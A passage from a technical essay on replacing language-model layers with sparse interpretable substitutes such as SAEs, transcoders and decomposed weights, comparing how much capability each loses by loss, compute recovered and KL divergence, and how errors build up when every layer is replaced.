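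In a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, MOLTs reconstructed the MLP's output better than transcoders with the same number of weights and active units. The smallest MOLTs beat transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. On an 18-layer model, MOLTs also responded to small input changes more like the original MLP. Lindsey and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. Matching the two methods by number of active units favours MOLTs, because one active transform of rank 512 does far more than one active feature.

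That extra capacity is a drawback for oversight. An active transform of rank 512 passes on up to 512 unlabelled dimensions of its input. Lindsey and colleagues found that it is about as easy to interpret when transforms activate as when features do, with one transform active on full stops and another on Spanish text. They found it harder to interpret what active transforms do, and they intend MOLTs to be used alongside SAEs that describe the inputs and outputs. A developer who deployed MOLTs alone would get a smaller and more accurate substitute, but the overseer might learn only that the Spanish transform was active, not what it passed on.

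## The capability cost of replacing one layer

The simplest way to find out how much capability is lost by replacing a layer is to replace only that layer and measure how much worse the model predicts ordinary text. The substitute then reads activations computed by the original layers, which are more accurate than those it would get from other substitutes. If replacing one layer already makes prediction too much worse, replacing every layer with substitutes of the same quality won't do better.

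Researchers usually measure the damage as a rise in cross-entropy loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true next token. A model that always gave the true token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 nats. Whether a rise is large depends on what it is compared with, and two common comparisons give opposite impressions of the same splice.

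### Two scores for the same splice

The older score compares the splice with deleting the activation altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{recon}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{clean}}}$$

$CE_{\text{clean}}$ is the original model's loss, $CE_{\text{recon}}$ is its loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and $CE_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss with the activation set to zero. The score is 100% if splicing in the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0% if it raises the loss as much as zeroing the activation does.

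Deletion is a very weak baseline. Setting the residual stream to zero halfway through a network erases everything the network has computed about the text, including which words are in it, so the later layers have almost no information to base a prediction on. Nearly any reconstruction beats deletion by a wide margin and so gets a high score.

In the best-known example, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network, using 40 billion tokens (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). The SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss, but they put this figure in a footnote because they think the measure makes poor reconstructions look better than they are. In the main text, they report that GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in has the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

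This second measure is the pretraining compute recovered, the share of the original's training compute at which the original had the same loss as the replacement has now. It comes out so much lower because of how loss falls during training. To a fair approximation, a language model trained with compute $C$ has a loss of

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is the part that no amount of compute removes. If the original used $C_0$, and the spliced model's loss matches what $C$ would have bought, then

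$$\frac{C}{C_0} = \left(\frac{CE_{\text{clean}} - E}{CE_{\text{recon}} - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is small, so $1/\alpha$ is large and small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. If $\alpha = 0.15$, for example, a splice that raises the removable part of the loss by 10% recovers only 53% of the compute, and one that raises it by 41% recovers 10%.

Compute recovered is the more useful of the two scores for deployment decisions because it compares GPT-4 with an SAE to a model that a customer could use instead. A customer who doesn't care about oversight could get the same average loss from an ordinary model trained with a tenth of the compute. That model would probably also be cheaper to run, whereas GPT-4 with an SAE costs at least as much per token as GPT-4 alone.

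Compute recovered also has weaknesses. It depends on a curve of loss against compute, which people get in different ways. Paulo and Belrose compared their spliced Pythia-160M with earlier checkpoints of the same model. With one transcoder, its loss matched that of a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data, and with one residual-stream SAE, a checkpoint trained on about 10%. The SAE probably does more damage because it replaces the whole residual stream at that point, while the transcoder replaces only what one layer adds to it. Comparing with checkpoints tends to favour the replacement, because a checkpoint saved partway through training usually has a higher loss than a model whose whole training schedule was planned for that budget. The percentages are also rough, because the checkpoints' losses on the prompts they used didn't fall steadily.

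Both scores also depend only on the probability of the token that came next. A replacement could get worse on some tokens and, by luck, better on others, and these changes would cancel out in its average loss. KL divergence would detect them because it compares the two models' whole output distributions. Gao and colleagues measured both KL divergence and the rise in loss for their SAEs, and found that each followed a smooth power law in the reconstruction error when the number of active features was fixed.

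### Splice costs in nine open models

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, spliced an SAE into the middle layer of each of nine open models and measured the rise in loss on Wikipedia text, in nats. Each SAE has four times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, and keeps 64 of them active per token. The last column is for a modified SAE that handles one direction separately, explained in the next part.

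| Model | Loss before the splice | Cost, standard SAE | Cost, one direction handled separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
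| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

When cross-entropy loss rises by 0.089 nats, the probability of the true next token typically falls by about 9%. When it rises by 0.238 nats, the probability typically falls by about 21%.

These costs would look small if expressed as loss recovered. Assume that a model with its residual stream set to zero guesses evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary, which gives a loss of about 11.8 nats for Llama and 10.8 for Pythia. By this estimate, Llama-3.1-8B would recover 99.0% of the loss and Pythia-6.9B 97.0%.

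A better comparison for Pythia-6.9B is with Pythia-1.4B, also in the table. With the standard SAE, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 2.967 + 0.238 = 3.205, slightly worse than the 3.190 of the unmodified Pythia-1.4B. EleutherAI trained both models on the same data, and the larger is about five times the size, so it took about five times the compute to train. One small SAE at one layer cancels the whole benefit of that extra compute. By this rough estimate, Pythia-6.9B with the SAE performs like a model trained with about 20% of its compute, even though it scores 97% on the older measure. Gemma-2-9B does better, losing about a third of its lead over Gemma-2-2B.

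The increase in loss from replacing a layer shows no clear trend with model size. But an increase of 0.1 nats is more serious in a strong model than in a weak one, because the strong model needs much more training compute to reduce its loss by that amount. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need more features to reach the same reconstruction error when the number of active features is fixed. Both facts are discouraging for the prospect of splicing substitutes into models much larger than these.

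In one respect, the table is too pessimistic as a guide to deployment. Delisle and Tan were studying how SAEs go wrong, so they did not need the best SAEs available. They trained each one on 5 million tokens, compared with 40 billion for the GPT-4 SAE. In GPT-2, doubling the number of features cut the reconstruction error by 12%, and doubling the number of active features cut it by 24%.

In other respects, this measurement is too favorable to the SAEs. Delisle and Tan trained and tested them on text from the same source and cut off every passage after 128 tokens. Gao and colleagues cut theirs off after 64. Short passages make the task easier, because earlier work had found that SAEs reconstruct early tokens more accurately. For that reason, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) ignored the first 200 tokens of every text in their measurements for *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.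 Most of the tokens a deployed model processes come well after the first 200.

### Massive activations

A third common score, variance explained, is the closest to the SAE training objective. It too can be very high even when the splice is mediocre. The Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs explain 99.96% of the variance in the activations, yet the standard splice reduces capability more in Qwen than in Llama.

The cause is massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions in a transformer. Early MLP layers produce them, and they help create attention sinks, positions that attention heads can attend to when no other position holds useful information. These values are so large that most of the variance in the middle layers lies along a single direction, the first principal component. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction accounts for 99.89% of the variance.

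Let $w_1$ be this share, and let FVU stand for the fraction of variance unexplained. The total then splits into two parts:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen, the SAEs miss 33% of the variance in all the other directions, which must carry the content of the text. But that 33% is multiplied by $1 - w_1$, or about 0.0011, so the total is 0.0004.

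Delisle and Tan fix this by taking the dominant direction out before the SAE sees the activation and adding it back afterwards. With $v_1$ for the direction, $\mu$ for the average activation, $D$ for the matrix of feature directions, $z$ for the feature activations and $b$ for a constant, the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x} = \mu + b + Dz + v_1 v_1^{\top}(x - \mu)$$

This change, called a bypass, lowers the splice cost in all nine models, by 44% in Qwen and by between 1% and 11% in the rest. On tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen uses about 63 of its 64 active features to rebuild the dominant direction, which leaves one for everything else. The bypass helps Qwen most because its SAE also uses about 27 of the 64 this way on ordinary tokens, compared with one to three in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B.

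The wasted features are also a nuisance for an overseer. Many different sets of features can produce a big value along one direction while their other effects cancel, and each training run results in a different set. In GPT-2, on average, only about 6% of the 50 features that matter most to the loss have a counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start. With the bypass, 73% do.

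This fix keeps the SAE from forming a complete cut, because the term $v_1 v_1^{\top}(x - \mu)$ carries one number per token from the original activation past the features. That is far less than the thousands of numbers in a full residual vector, and a developer could narrow the channel further by rounding the number to a few levels, but it would still be a path that no feature describes.

For some models, an ordinary SAE may be enough if the developer keeps the original activation at a fixed first token, as with the CLT. In Llama-3.1-8B, the massive activations are mostly at the first token, and leaving that position out reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen, the share stays at 99.7% even without the first token, so this wouldn't help.

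### What the discarded error contains

The bypass removes some error that better engineering could always have removed. Even with the bypass, Delisle and Tan's SAEs miss between 11% and 28% of the variance outside the dominant direction, and it would be useful to know what that variance consists of before discarding it.

Since an SAE is a fixed function, the activation $x$ completely determines the error $\varepsilon$, and anyone can compute it by running the SAE. Engels and colleagues asked how much of it a far simpler tool could predict, namely a single matrix $B$ applied to the activation:

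$$\varepsilon = Bx + \varepsilon_{\text{nonlinear}}$$

On public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. The error's squared length was easier to predict. For most SAEs, a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ explained between 70% and 95% of its variance.

Engels and colleagues think the result means that the SAEs fail to learn whole regions of the activation space. If SAEs missed only scattered rare concepts, one might expect a matrix to predict their error much less accurately. The cosine similarity between the predicted error and $x$ is only about 0.5, which counts against another explanation they considered, that SAE reconstructions are about 10% too short and the matrix merely scales them back up. In that case, the predicted error would point in the same direction as $x$.

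Wider SAEs reduce the error, but by less and less. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with about 60 active features per token, the fraction of variance unexplained follows the fit

$$\text{FVU}(W) = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

where $W$ is the number of features. The fit gives 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for a million. An infinitely wide SAE would still miss 18.6%. The nonlinear part of the error stays at roughly 12% of the variance across this whole range of widths, so almost all the improvement comes from the part that a matrix can predict. At other layers the nonlinear part does shrink a little as SAEs get wider.

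Gao and colleagues had found something similar in GPT-4. Their formula for the reconstruction error also includes a term that doesn't depend on width:

$$e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The estimated fraction of variance that would remain unexplained however wide the SAE became is 0.20 with $k = 32$ active features and 0.18 with $k = 128$. Two teams with different models and different SAEs therefore both put this fraction at a little under a fifth, extrapolating from SAEs of finite width.

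Gao and colleagues suggested that the floor might come partly from unstructured noise in the activations. If so, discarding that noise should do little harm in deployment. In a relevant experiment, Engels and colleagues spliced in the reconstruction plus only the linear part of the error, then the reconstruction plus only the nonlinear part, and measured how much of the lost performance each restored. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps restored slightly more. So discarding the nonlinear error does lower the model's performance.

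This doesn't prove that the nonlinear part contains useful information the SAE missed, because the error also includes corrections of the SAE's own mistakes. If the SAE wrongly activates a feature for legal language on a recipe, the error contains that feature's direction with a minus sign, and adding the error back cancels the mistake. A replacement model therefore loses some of the original's information and also adds spurious features. Discussions of what an SAE "fails to capture" tend to leave out these spurious features, which affect a deployed system's output just as other features do.

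One source of such mistakes is the encoder, which picks the active features in a single quick pass. Engels and colleagues replaced it with a slower search for the best combination of features on each token. The total error fell by only 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear part barely changed, so choosing better features from the same dictionary evidently doesn't solve the problem.

Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower in automated interpretability tests. They conclude that the nonlinear part probably contains fewer concepts that the original SAE has yet to learn as features. The differences are modest, and some of the nonlinear error may well have a readable structure that SAEs can't express. Some of it could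 also be partly computed concepts. A concept that takes several layers to compute may not resemble any feature at the SAE's layer, and dropping the early stages would stop later layers from completing it.

Allowing more active features reduces the nonlinear part. Researchers reading an SAE tend to avoid doing this, but a developer running the replacement could do it. A model with 500 active features per token would be tedious to inspect by hand, but it would probably perform better, and only information in those features would pass through.

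### Comparing the error with random noise

Engels and colleagues recount that in 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced a network's activations with SAE reconstructions and found that these raised the loss more than random perturbations equally far from the original activations. Gurnee called the errors pathological. At the time, this suggested that SAEs systematically dropped information the network relied on.

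The comparison was unfair to the SAEs. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions points mostly where real activations hardly ever vary, so later layers are unlikely to respond much to changes there. In follow-up work that Engels and colleagues also describe, Heimersheim and Mendel, and then Lee and Heimersheim, moved the activation along the difference between two randomly chosen real activations. The gap disappeared with this more demanding baseline, which keeps the perturbation among directions that the network uses.

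SAE errors seem to do about as much harm as any realistic change of the same size, so developers don't need to look for a special flaw in the error and can expect the harm to decrease as the error gets smaller. But the error lies in directions that later layers use, so removing it changes what the model does.

### Skills that an average can hide

The loss increases in the table are averages over every token in a body of text, and most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a hundred requires arithmetic, and a splice destroys this ability, reducing the probability of the right digit from 50% to 0.3%. The loss on those tokens rises by about 5 nats, but the average loss rises by only 0.05 nats, less than any increase in the table. A model that had become slightly worse at everything could have the same average increase.

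There is reason to think that SAEs lose rare concepts first. Training favors features that lower the average error, and a feature for a concept that appears once in a million tokens can't lower it by much. According to Engels and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found that whether an SAE had a feature for a particular chemical element, city, animal or food depended predictably on how often that concept occurred. Larger dictionaries include features for rarer concepts. But Engels and colleagues' results show that larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same contexts as smaller ones, so SAEs may handle some kinds of text poorly at any size anyone is likely to train.

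Benchmarks would show whether the increase in loss affects what the model can do. Anders and Bloom tested a model on standard language benchmarks with SAE reconstructions inserted as early as 2024. But Gao and colleagues judged their SAEs by loss, by whether they contained certain expected features, and by how explainable the features were and how limited their effects were, none of which tests the model's skills. Delisle and Tan measured the increase in loss on encyclopedia prose, which contains little mathematics or code. An increase of 0.089 nats on such text doesn't show whether Llama-3.1-8B could still write a working program with the SAE in place.

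Loss can also understate how much a splice harms long answers. Researchers measure loss by giving the model the true text up to each point and scoring its prediction of the next token, but a deployed model has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. If a splice added a 0.1% chance per token of an error that the model couldn't recover from, the average loss would barely change, but only about 14% of 2,000-token solutions would avoid such an error.

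The most informative experiment would give the same test of knowledge, mathematics and code, with long answers, to three models: the original, the original with one SAE spliced in, and a smaller ordinary model with the same average loss as the spliced one. If the spliced model scored well below the smaller one on mathematics, for example, then even the 10% figure for GPT-4 would overstate how much capability remains after splicing.

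## How errors build up when every layer is replaced

When a developer replaces every layer, only the first substitute reads activations that the original model computed. Each later substitute reads activations that the earlier ones have altered, and adds its own error.

Researchers ordinarily train transcoders on activations recorded from the original model, so the training inputs never contain another transcoder's errors. This training therefore doesn't prepare a transcoder for the errors it receives from earlier layers when every layer is replaced.

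### How an error passes from layer to layer

Let $x$ be the input that an MLP receives in the original model. In the replacement model, the transcoder for that layer receives $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the error it inherits from earlier layers. The original MLP would have put out $M(x)$, but the transcoder puts out $T(x + \delta)$. The difference has two parts:

$$T(x+\delta) - M(x) = \big[M(x+\delta) - M(x)\big] + \big[T(x+\delta) - M(x+\delta)\big]$$

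The first bracket is the effect of the inherited error. Even a perfect copy of the MLP would produce it, because the input already contains errors from earlier layers. The second bracket is the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's on that same input. It may be larger than the reconstruction error measured in training, because the input is unlike the transcoder's training data.

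The residual stream adds the whole difference to $\delta$ and passes the sum to the next layer. Attention makes further changes by computing its weights from the altered vectors and copying errors between token positions.

How fast the error grows depends on whether the layers amplify or dampen the errors they receive from earlier layers. Suppose each layer of a 26-layer model adds an error of size 1 and multiplies the error it receives by a fixed factor. If all the errors point the same way, the total reaches 26 with a factor of 1, about 109 with a factor of 1.1, and about 9 with a factor of 0.9. If they point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and a factor of 1 gives a total of about 5. So the size of each substitute's error isn't enough to predict how well the substitutes will perform together.

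Sparse substitutes are also sensitive to small changes because they switch features on and off. Suppose a feature is active only above a threshold of 1, and the original activations would give it a value of 1.05. If the inherited error lowers this to 0.95, the feature's output falls from 1.05 to 0. The output of a neuron with a smooth response would have changed by about 0.1. With a TopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of features, a feature that shouldn't be active also replaces the one that drops out.

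A clean-input test doesn't measure how errors build up. It gives each substitute the activations that the original model computed, which sets the input error $\delta$ to zero but requires running the original model too. An error-propagating test runs the substitutes in order and gives each one the activations produced by the earlier substitutes, so it is the only one of the two that evaluates a system that could run without the original model.

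### Language models with every MLP replaced

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and replaced all the MLPs at once, so errors from earlier layers carried into later ones. The average loss on web text rose from 3.59 to 4.23 nats. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose from about 36 to 69. A perplexity of 69 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 69 equally likely tokens.

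Keeping the original MLPs in the first and last layers lowered the loss to 4.06, a perplexity of 58. This restored only a sixth of the layers but removed about a quarter of the added loss. Although these figures are old and come from transcoders made for tracing circuits in a small model, they show that a full replacement can raise the loss several times as much as a single splice. Delisle and Tan's SAE raised GPT-2's loss by 0.081 nats, compared with 0.64 here, though they used a different substitute and different text.

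The damage was much worse in a specialised model. In *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) studied a 410-million-parameter language model that identifies cell types. It reads each cell as a list of gene names, ordered roughly by how active the genes are. They trained a transcoder with 8,192 features for each MLP, using 60 million tokens of heart-cell data. Replacing all the MLPs raised the validation loss from 2.48 to 4.63, so the typical probability of the true next token fell to less than an eighth of its previous value. The average KL divergence from the original model was 2.41 nats.

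With the MLPs removed, the loss was 12.67. The replacement would score 79% on the older loss-recovered measure, which uses that loss as its baseline. This baseline is worse than random guessing, since a model that guessed evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. Hosokawa and colleagues used the comparison to show that the transcoders had captured a good deal of what the MLPs do. That is a reasonable standard for finding circuits, but it would be very low for a model that doctors or biologists relied on.

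Ameisen and colleagues tested a larger set of features with a different measure. Their largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for an 18-layer model has 10 million features, each of which can write to several layers. When they ran it in place of all the MLPs and computed attention as usual, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The share rose as they added features, and CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders.

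To leave out "boring" tokens, Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts on which the original model's prediction was right but its confidence was below 80%. Boring tokens, such as the second half of a common name, are easy to predict, and a replacement would probably get most of them right. If a fifth of the tokens in ordinary text were as uncertain as the ones in these prompts, and the replacement matched the original on all the others, the overall match rate would be 90%.

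Some mismatches are also harmless. If the original gives "big" a probability of 40% and "large" 38%, a slight disturbance can reverse their order without making the text worse. But uncertain tokens include many of the choices that determine what an answer says. The 50% figure is good evidence that the replacement differs noticeably from the original on such choices, but it doesn't measure how much capability the replacement has lost.

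### Sparse autoencoders at several layers

In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) ran clean-input and error-propagating tests on the same substitutes and got very different results. They put SAEs along the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, and replaced the activations at four, five or seven layers between layer 2 and layer 26, depending on the spacing. Each SAE had 65,536 features, with 160 active per token.

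They compared ordinary SAEs with a new version, the residualized SAE (ReSAE). Because a transformer layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, much of the activation at a later layer is predictable from an earlier one. Ordinary SAEs at different layers spend many of their features on the same carried-forward information. To avoid this, Poduval and colleagues fit a matrix $A$ and a constant $c$ that predict the activation $h$ at one chosen layer $m+1$ from the activation at the chosen layer before it, $m$. The SAE at the later layer learns only the remainder:

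$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A\,h_m + c)$$

To reconstruct the later activation, they add the prediction back, starting from the earlier reconstruction:

$$\hat{h}_{m+1} = A\,\hat{h}_m + c + \hat{r}_{m+1}$$

Since $A$ acts on $\hat{h}_m$ and not on the original activation, everything a ReSAE outputs is made of features and constants, and no unlabelled part of the original activation passes through. The design also limits the spread of errors. If a mistake in $\hat{h}_m$ shifts the next activation by roughly the amount that $A$ predicts, subtracting the prediction removes the shift, so the next SAE receives an input closer to those it was trained on.

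In the clean-input test, ReSAEs raised Gemma's loss by only 0.026 to 0.058 nats. In the error-propagating test, they raised it by 0.743 to 1.093 nats, at least 13 times as much, and ordinary SAEs raised it by 1.591 to 2.371 nats. The clean-input test therefore greatly understates the damage from replacing Gemma's activations at seven layers. Even the smallest ReSAE rise in the error-propagating test cuts the typical probability of the true next token by about half. That rise is more than three times the difference in loss between the unmodified Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B in Delisle and Tan's measurements, so the replacement is probably much weaker than the smaller model.

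Part of the gap comes from how clean-input tests work on the residual stream, where an SAE replaces the whole vector. If the last SAE reads a clean activation and writes its reconstruction at every position, it erases whatever the earlier SAEs did. For ordinary SAEs, the score then measures only the last one, however many the researchers inserted. A ReSAE's last reconstruction builds on the earlier ones through $A$, but the clean-input result still doesn't depend on how the original layers in between process altered activations.

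Poduval and colleagues also measured whether the combined damage exceeds the sum of its parts. For a set of layers $S$, they calculated

$$OI(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}}$$

where $\Delta_S$ is the rise in loss from replacing all the layers together and $\Delta_{\{\ell\}}$ is the rise from replacing layer $\ell$ alone. They did this for layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B. For ordinary SAEs, the result was well below zero, especially when few features were active. Replacing the four layers together did less damage than the four separate costs would suggest, probably because a later SAE can't lose information that an earlier one has already dropped.

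Errors therefore compound in the sense that the total loss grows as more layers are replaced and each later substitute gets a worse input, but the total increase need not exceed the sum of the increases from replacing each layer alone. With 80 or more active features, ReSAEs had scores much closer to zero, which makes their combined increase in loss easier to predict from single-layer tests but doesn't make it small.

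The original Pythia-1.4B had a loss of 2.260 nats, and ReSAEs with 320 active features had a loss of 2.398 in the clean-input test. The error-propagating test was harder for both designs. In that test, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active features, and ReSAEs did better with 160 or 320. If a ReSAE has too few active features to describe what is new at its layer, the matrix can't supply the missing information.

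### Close reconstruction and good replacement

ReSAEs reconstruct activations less accurately than ordinary SAEs. On Pythia, they explained between 78% and 86% of the variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs. Yet their loss in the clean-input test was lower at every level of sparsity. Their errors seem to be in directions that affect later layers less.

The two measures diverge more in another experiment. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tests MLPs pruned to their most active neurons, typically 32, 64 or 128 per token. In Gemma 3 4B without further training, the fraction of variance unexplained is above 1, which means that always guessing the average MLP output would be more accurate. This is probably because Gemma 3 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and removing most of the neurons disrupts that scaling.

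The researchers then trained one linear map per layer to correct the pruned output $y$:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b$$

They started with a map that left $y$ unchanged and trained it for 10,000 steps, or about 160 million tokens. In Gemma 3 4B, each map has about 6.6 million weights, whereas a transcoder with 262,144 features has about 1.3 billion. With this correction, the pruned neurons had a lower KL divergence from the original model than the transcoders did, although they still reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. The same pattern appeared in other Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Adding a skip connection and further corrections for individual neurons improved reconstruction but not the KL divergence.

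This reverses an earlier finding by Ameisen and colleagues that neurons were worse than transcoder features on both measures, but they had only set the less active neurons to zero, without training anything to correct the result.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* concludes that transcoders spend some of their capacity on structure that improves reconstruction without affecting what the model does. This may be right, but the comparison favours the neurons. The neurons' linear maps were trained partly on the KL divergence itself, so training could adjust each map to account for the errors in other layers that most harmed the final output. The paper describes no such training for the transcoders, so some of the neurons' advantage could come from this training.

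The paper also contains evidence that transcoders handle altered inputs badly. A network's Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3. So when an earlier error shifts the input a little, the transcoder's output changes quite differently from how the MLP's would. Pruned neurons did as well as transcoders or better across the late layers, even without the linear map.

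This mismatch plausibly contributes to the transcoders' higher KL divergence, but the experiment doesn't establish that it does. A substitute that barely responded to its input would have a poor Jacobian but would also dampen inherited errors. One could settle the question by adding realistic errors of increasing size to the clean inputs and measuring how much of the error each kind of substitute passes on.

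The neurons' advantage also depends on the substitute's purpose. Error-corrected attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a single prompt, are often scored by the share of influence that passes through features rather than error terms. Transcoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, scored higher than pruned neurons at the usual levels of sparsity. A researcher who wants a readable graph and an operator who wants a model that works on its own could therefore prefer different substitutes for the same network.

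### Splitting all the weights of a small model

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how replacing attention and MLP weights together affects the loss. Their method, VPD, splits each weight matrix into many simple pieces and predicts which ones the model needs at each token. In their four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the loss depends heavily on what happens to the pieces VPD marks as unneeded. Every row after the first leaves out the small part of the weights that no piece captures.

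| Pieces that run | Validation loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed pieces on, the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with importance above 0 on, the others off | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.1 on, the others off | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
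| Pieces with importance above 0.5 on, the others off | 3.02 | 8.0% |

When all the pieces are active, errors propagate through the layers as in an ordinary test of this kind. The result is very good, but an overseer gets no short list of the pieces that mattered. The masked tests propagate errors only partly, because the masked weights act on altered activations while the importance values come from the original model's clean activations. If an operator had to compute those values from the masked model's own activations, they would probably be less accurate and the loss higher.

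Turning off the unneeded pieces raises the loss by about 0.1 nats compared with leaving them at random strengths. One reason may be that VPD trains with random strengths, so turning everything else off differs more from the training conditions. Another possible reason is that thousands of unneeded pieces can each contribute a little at any position, so removing all of them makes the predictions noticeably worse even though removing one may have almost no effect.

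The harm also depends on whether the errors reinforce each other. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with an adversarial search, like the one in VPD's training, for the most damaging strengths of the unneeded pieces. The KL divergence from the original was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of the search and 25 nats after 160. An operator who always turned the unneeded pieces off wouldn't face this adversary, since nobody could set the pieces' strengths. But the result shows that changes which look harmless when chosen at random can ruin the output when they all push in the same harmful direction.

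Bushnaq and colleagues point out that 8% to 27% for a whole network compares well with the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for a single SAE in GPT-4, though the comparison assumes that both models used their training compute about equally well. Errors also have few layers in which to build up in a four-layer network, and the same rise in loss usually means losing a larger share of compute in a strong model than in a weak one. VPD's result is encouraging for small models, but it doesn't show that a large model would keep a quarter of its compute.

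They also compared VPD with per-layer transcoders and CLTs on the same model, this time replacing only the four MLPs. Counts of active units are hard to compare across these methods, because one CLT feature writes to several layers, while VPD uses pieces from two matrices in every MLP. They therefore measured sparsity in three ways: active units per module, active units per reconstructed MLP output, and total active parameters. VPD had the lowest loss for a given sparsity on all three measures.

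But VPD trains on the output of the whole network, whereas transcoders normally train to reproduce the output of each MLP. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the methods on matching objectives, VPD no longer had a consistent lead. The training objective may also explain at least part of the neuron result, because in both experiments a method trained on the final output beat one that, judging by the papers, was trained only to copy activations.

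VPD kept one advantage in the matched comparison, which was that its performance varied less between kinds of test. Transcoders trained on the final output did well on the kind of test they were trained for, but less well on others. A developer who knows exactly how a replacement will run could train for those conditions and might accept this weakness. It is a bigger problem for someone who wants to switch transcoders on and off after training, for example to use the original MLPs for some requests.

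### From one token to a long answer

Researchers computed all these language-model losses on existing text, so even a test that lets errors propagate through the layers leaves out the mistakes that a deployed model would generate and then take as input.

KL divergence gives one way to see how small differences add up. Let $P$ be the original model's probability distribution and $Q$ the replacement's. For an answer of $T$ tokens,

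$$KL\big(P(y_{1:T})\,\|\,Q(y_{1:T})\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}\Big[KL\big(P(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The divergence over a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each token. At 0.01 nats per token, a 2,000-token answer accumulates 20 nats. The replacement would then typically be about 500 million times less likely than the original to produce the original's exact answer.

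That number sounds worse than it is. A long answer can be worded in so many ways that any particular wording is extremely improbable, so a model can be very unlikely to repeat the original's wording and still give an equally good answer. The formula also averages only over text that the original wrote, so it doesn't measure how the replacement behaves after writing something the original would not have, which is when an error is most likely to lead to others.

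Matching rates have a similar limitation. If both models always pick their most likely token and agree on 90% of tokens, as in the made-up estimate for the CLT, their answers will first differ after about 10 tokens on average. After that, the models are continuing different texts, so comparing them token by token is no longer useful. The difference may only affect style in an essay, but one wrong symbol in a program or proof can make everything after it useless. To tell these cases apart, evaluators have to let the replacement write complete answers and grade them.

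Little of the evidence on full replacement comes from letting the model write its own text. The GPT-2, single-cell, CLT, ReSAE and pruned-neuron results all measure predictions on given text. Bushnaq and colleagues let their decomposed model write freely and judged that it usually behaved much like the original. Even after 20 steps of the adversarial search, the output wasn't complete nonsense. But they compared the samples by eye, and a 67-million-parameter model can't do much that requires a long chain of correct steps. Transcoder adapters stay coherent over thousands of tokens, but they leave much of the original computation in place.

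The best numerical test of free generation comes from images. *DifFRACT* studies FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that produces a picture in four denoising steps. Each step starts from the previous step's output, much as a language model generates each token based on those it has already generated. Errors can therefore build up across the layers within a step and then across steps.

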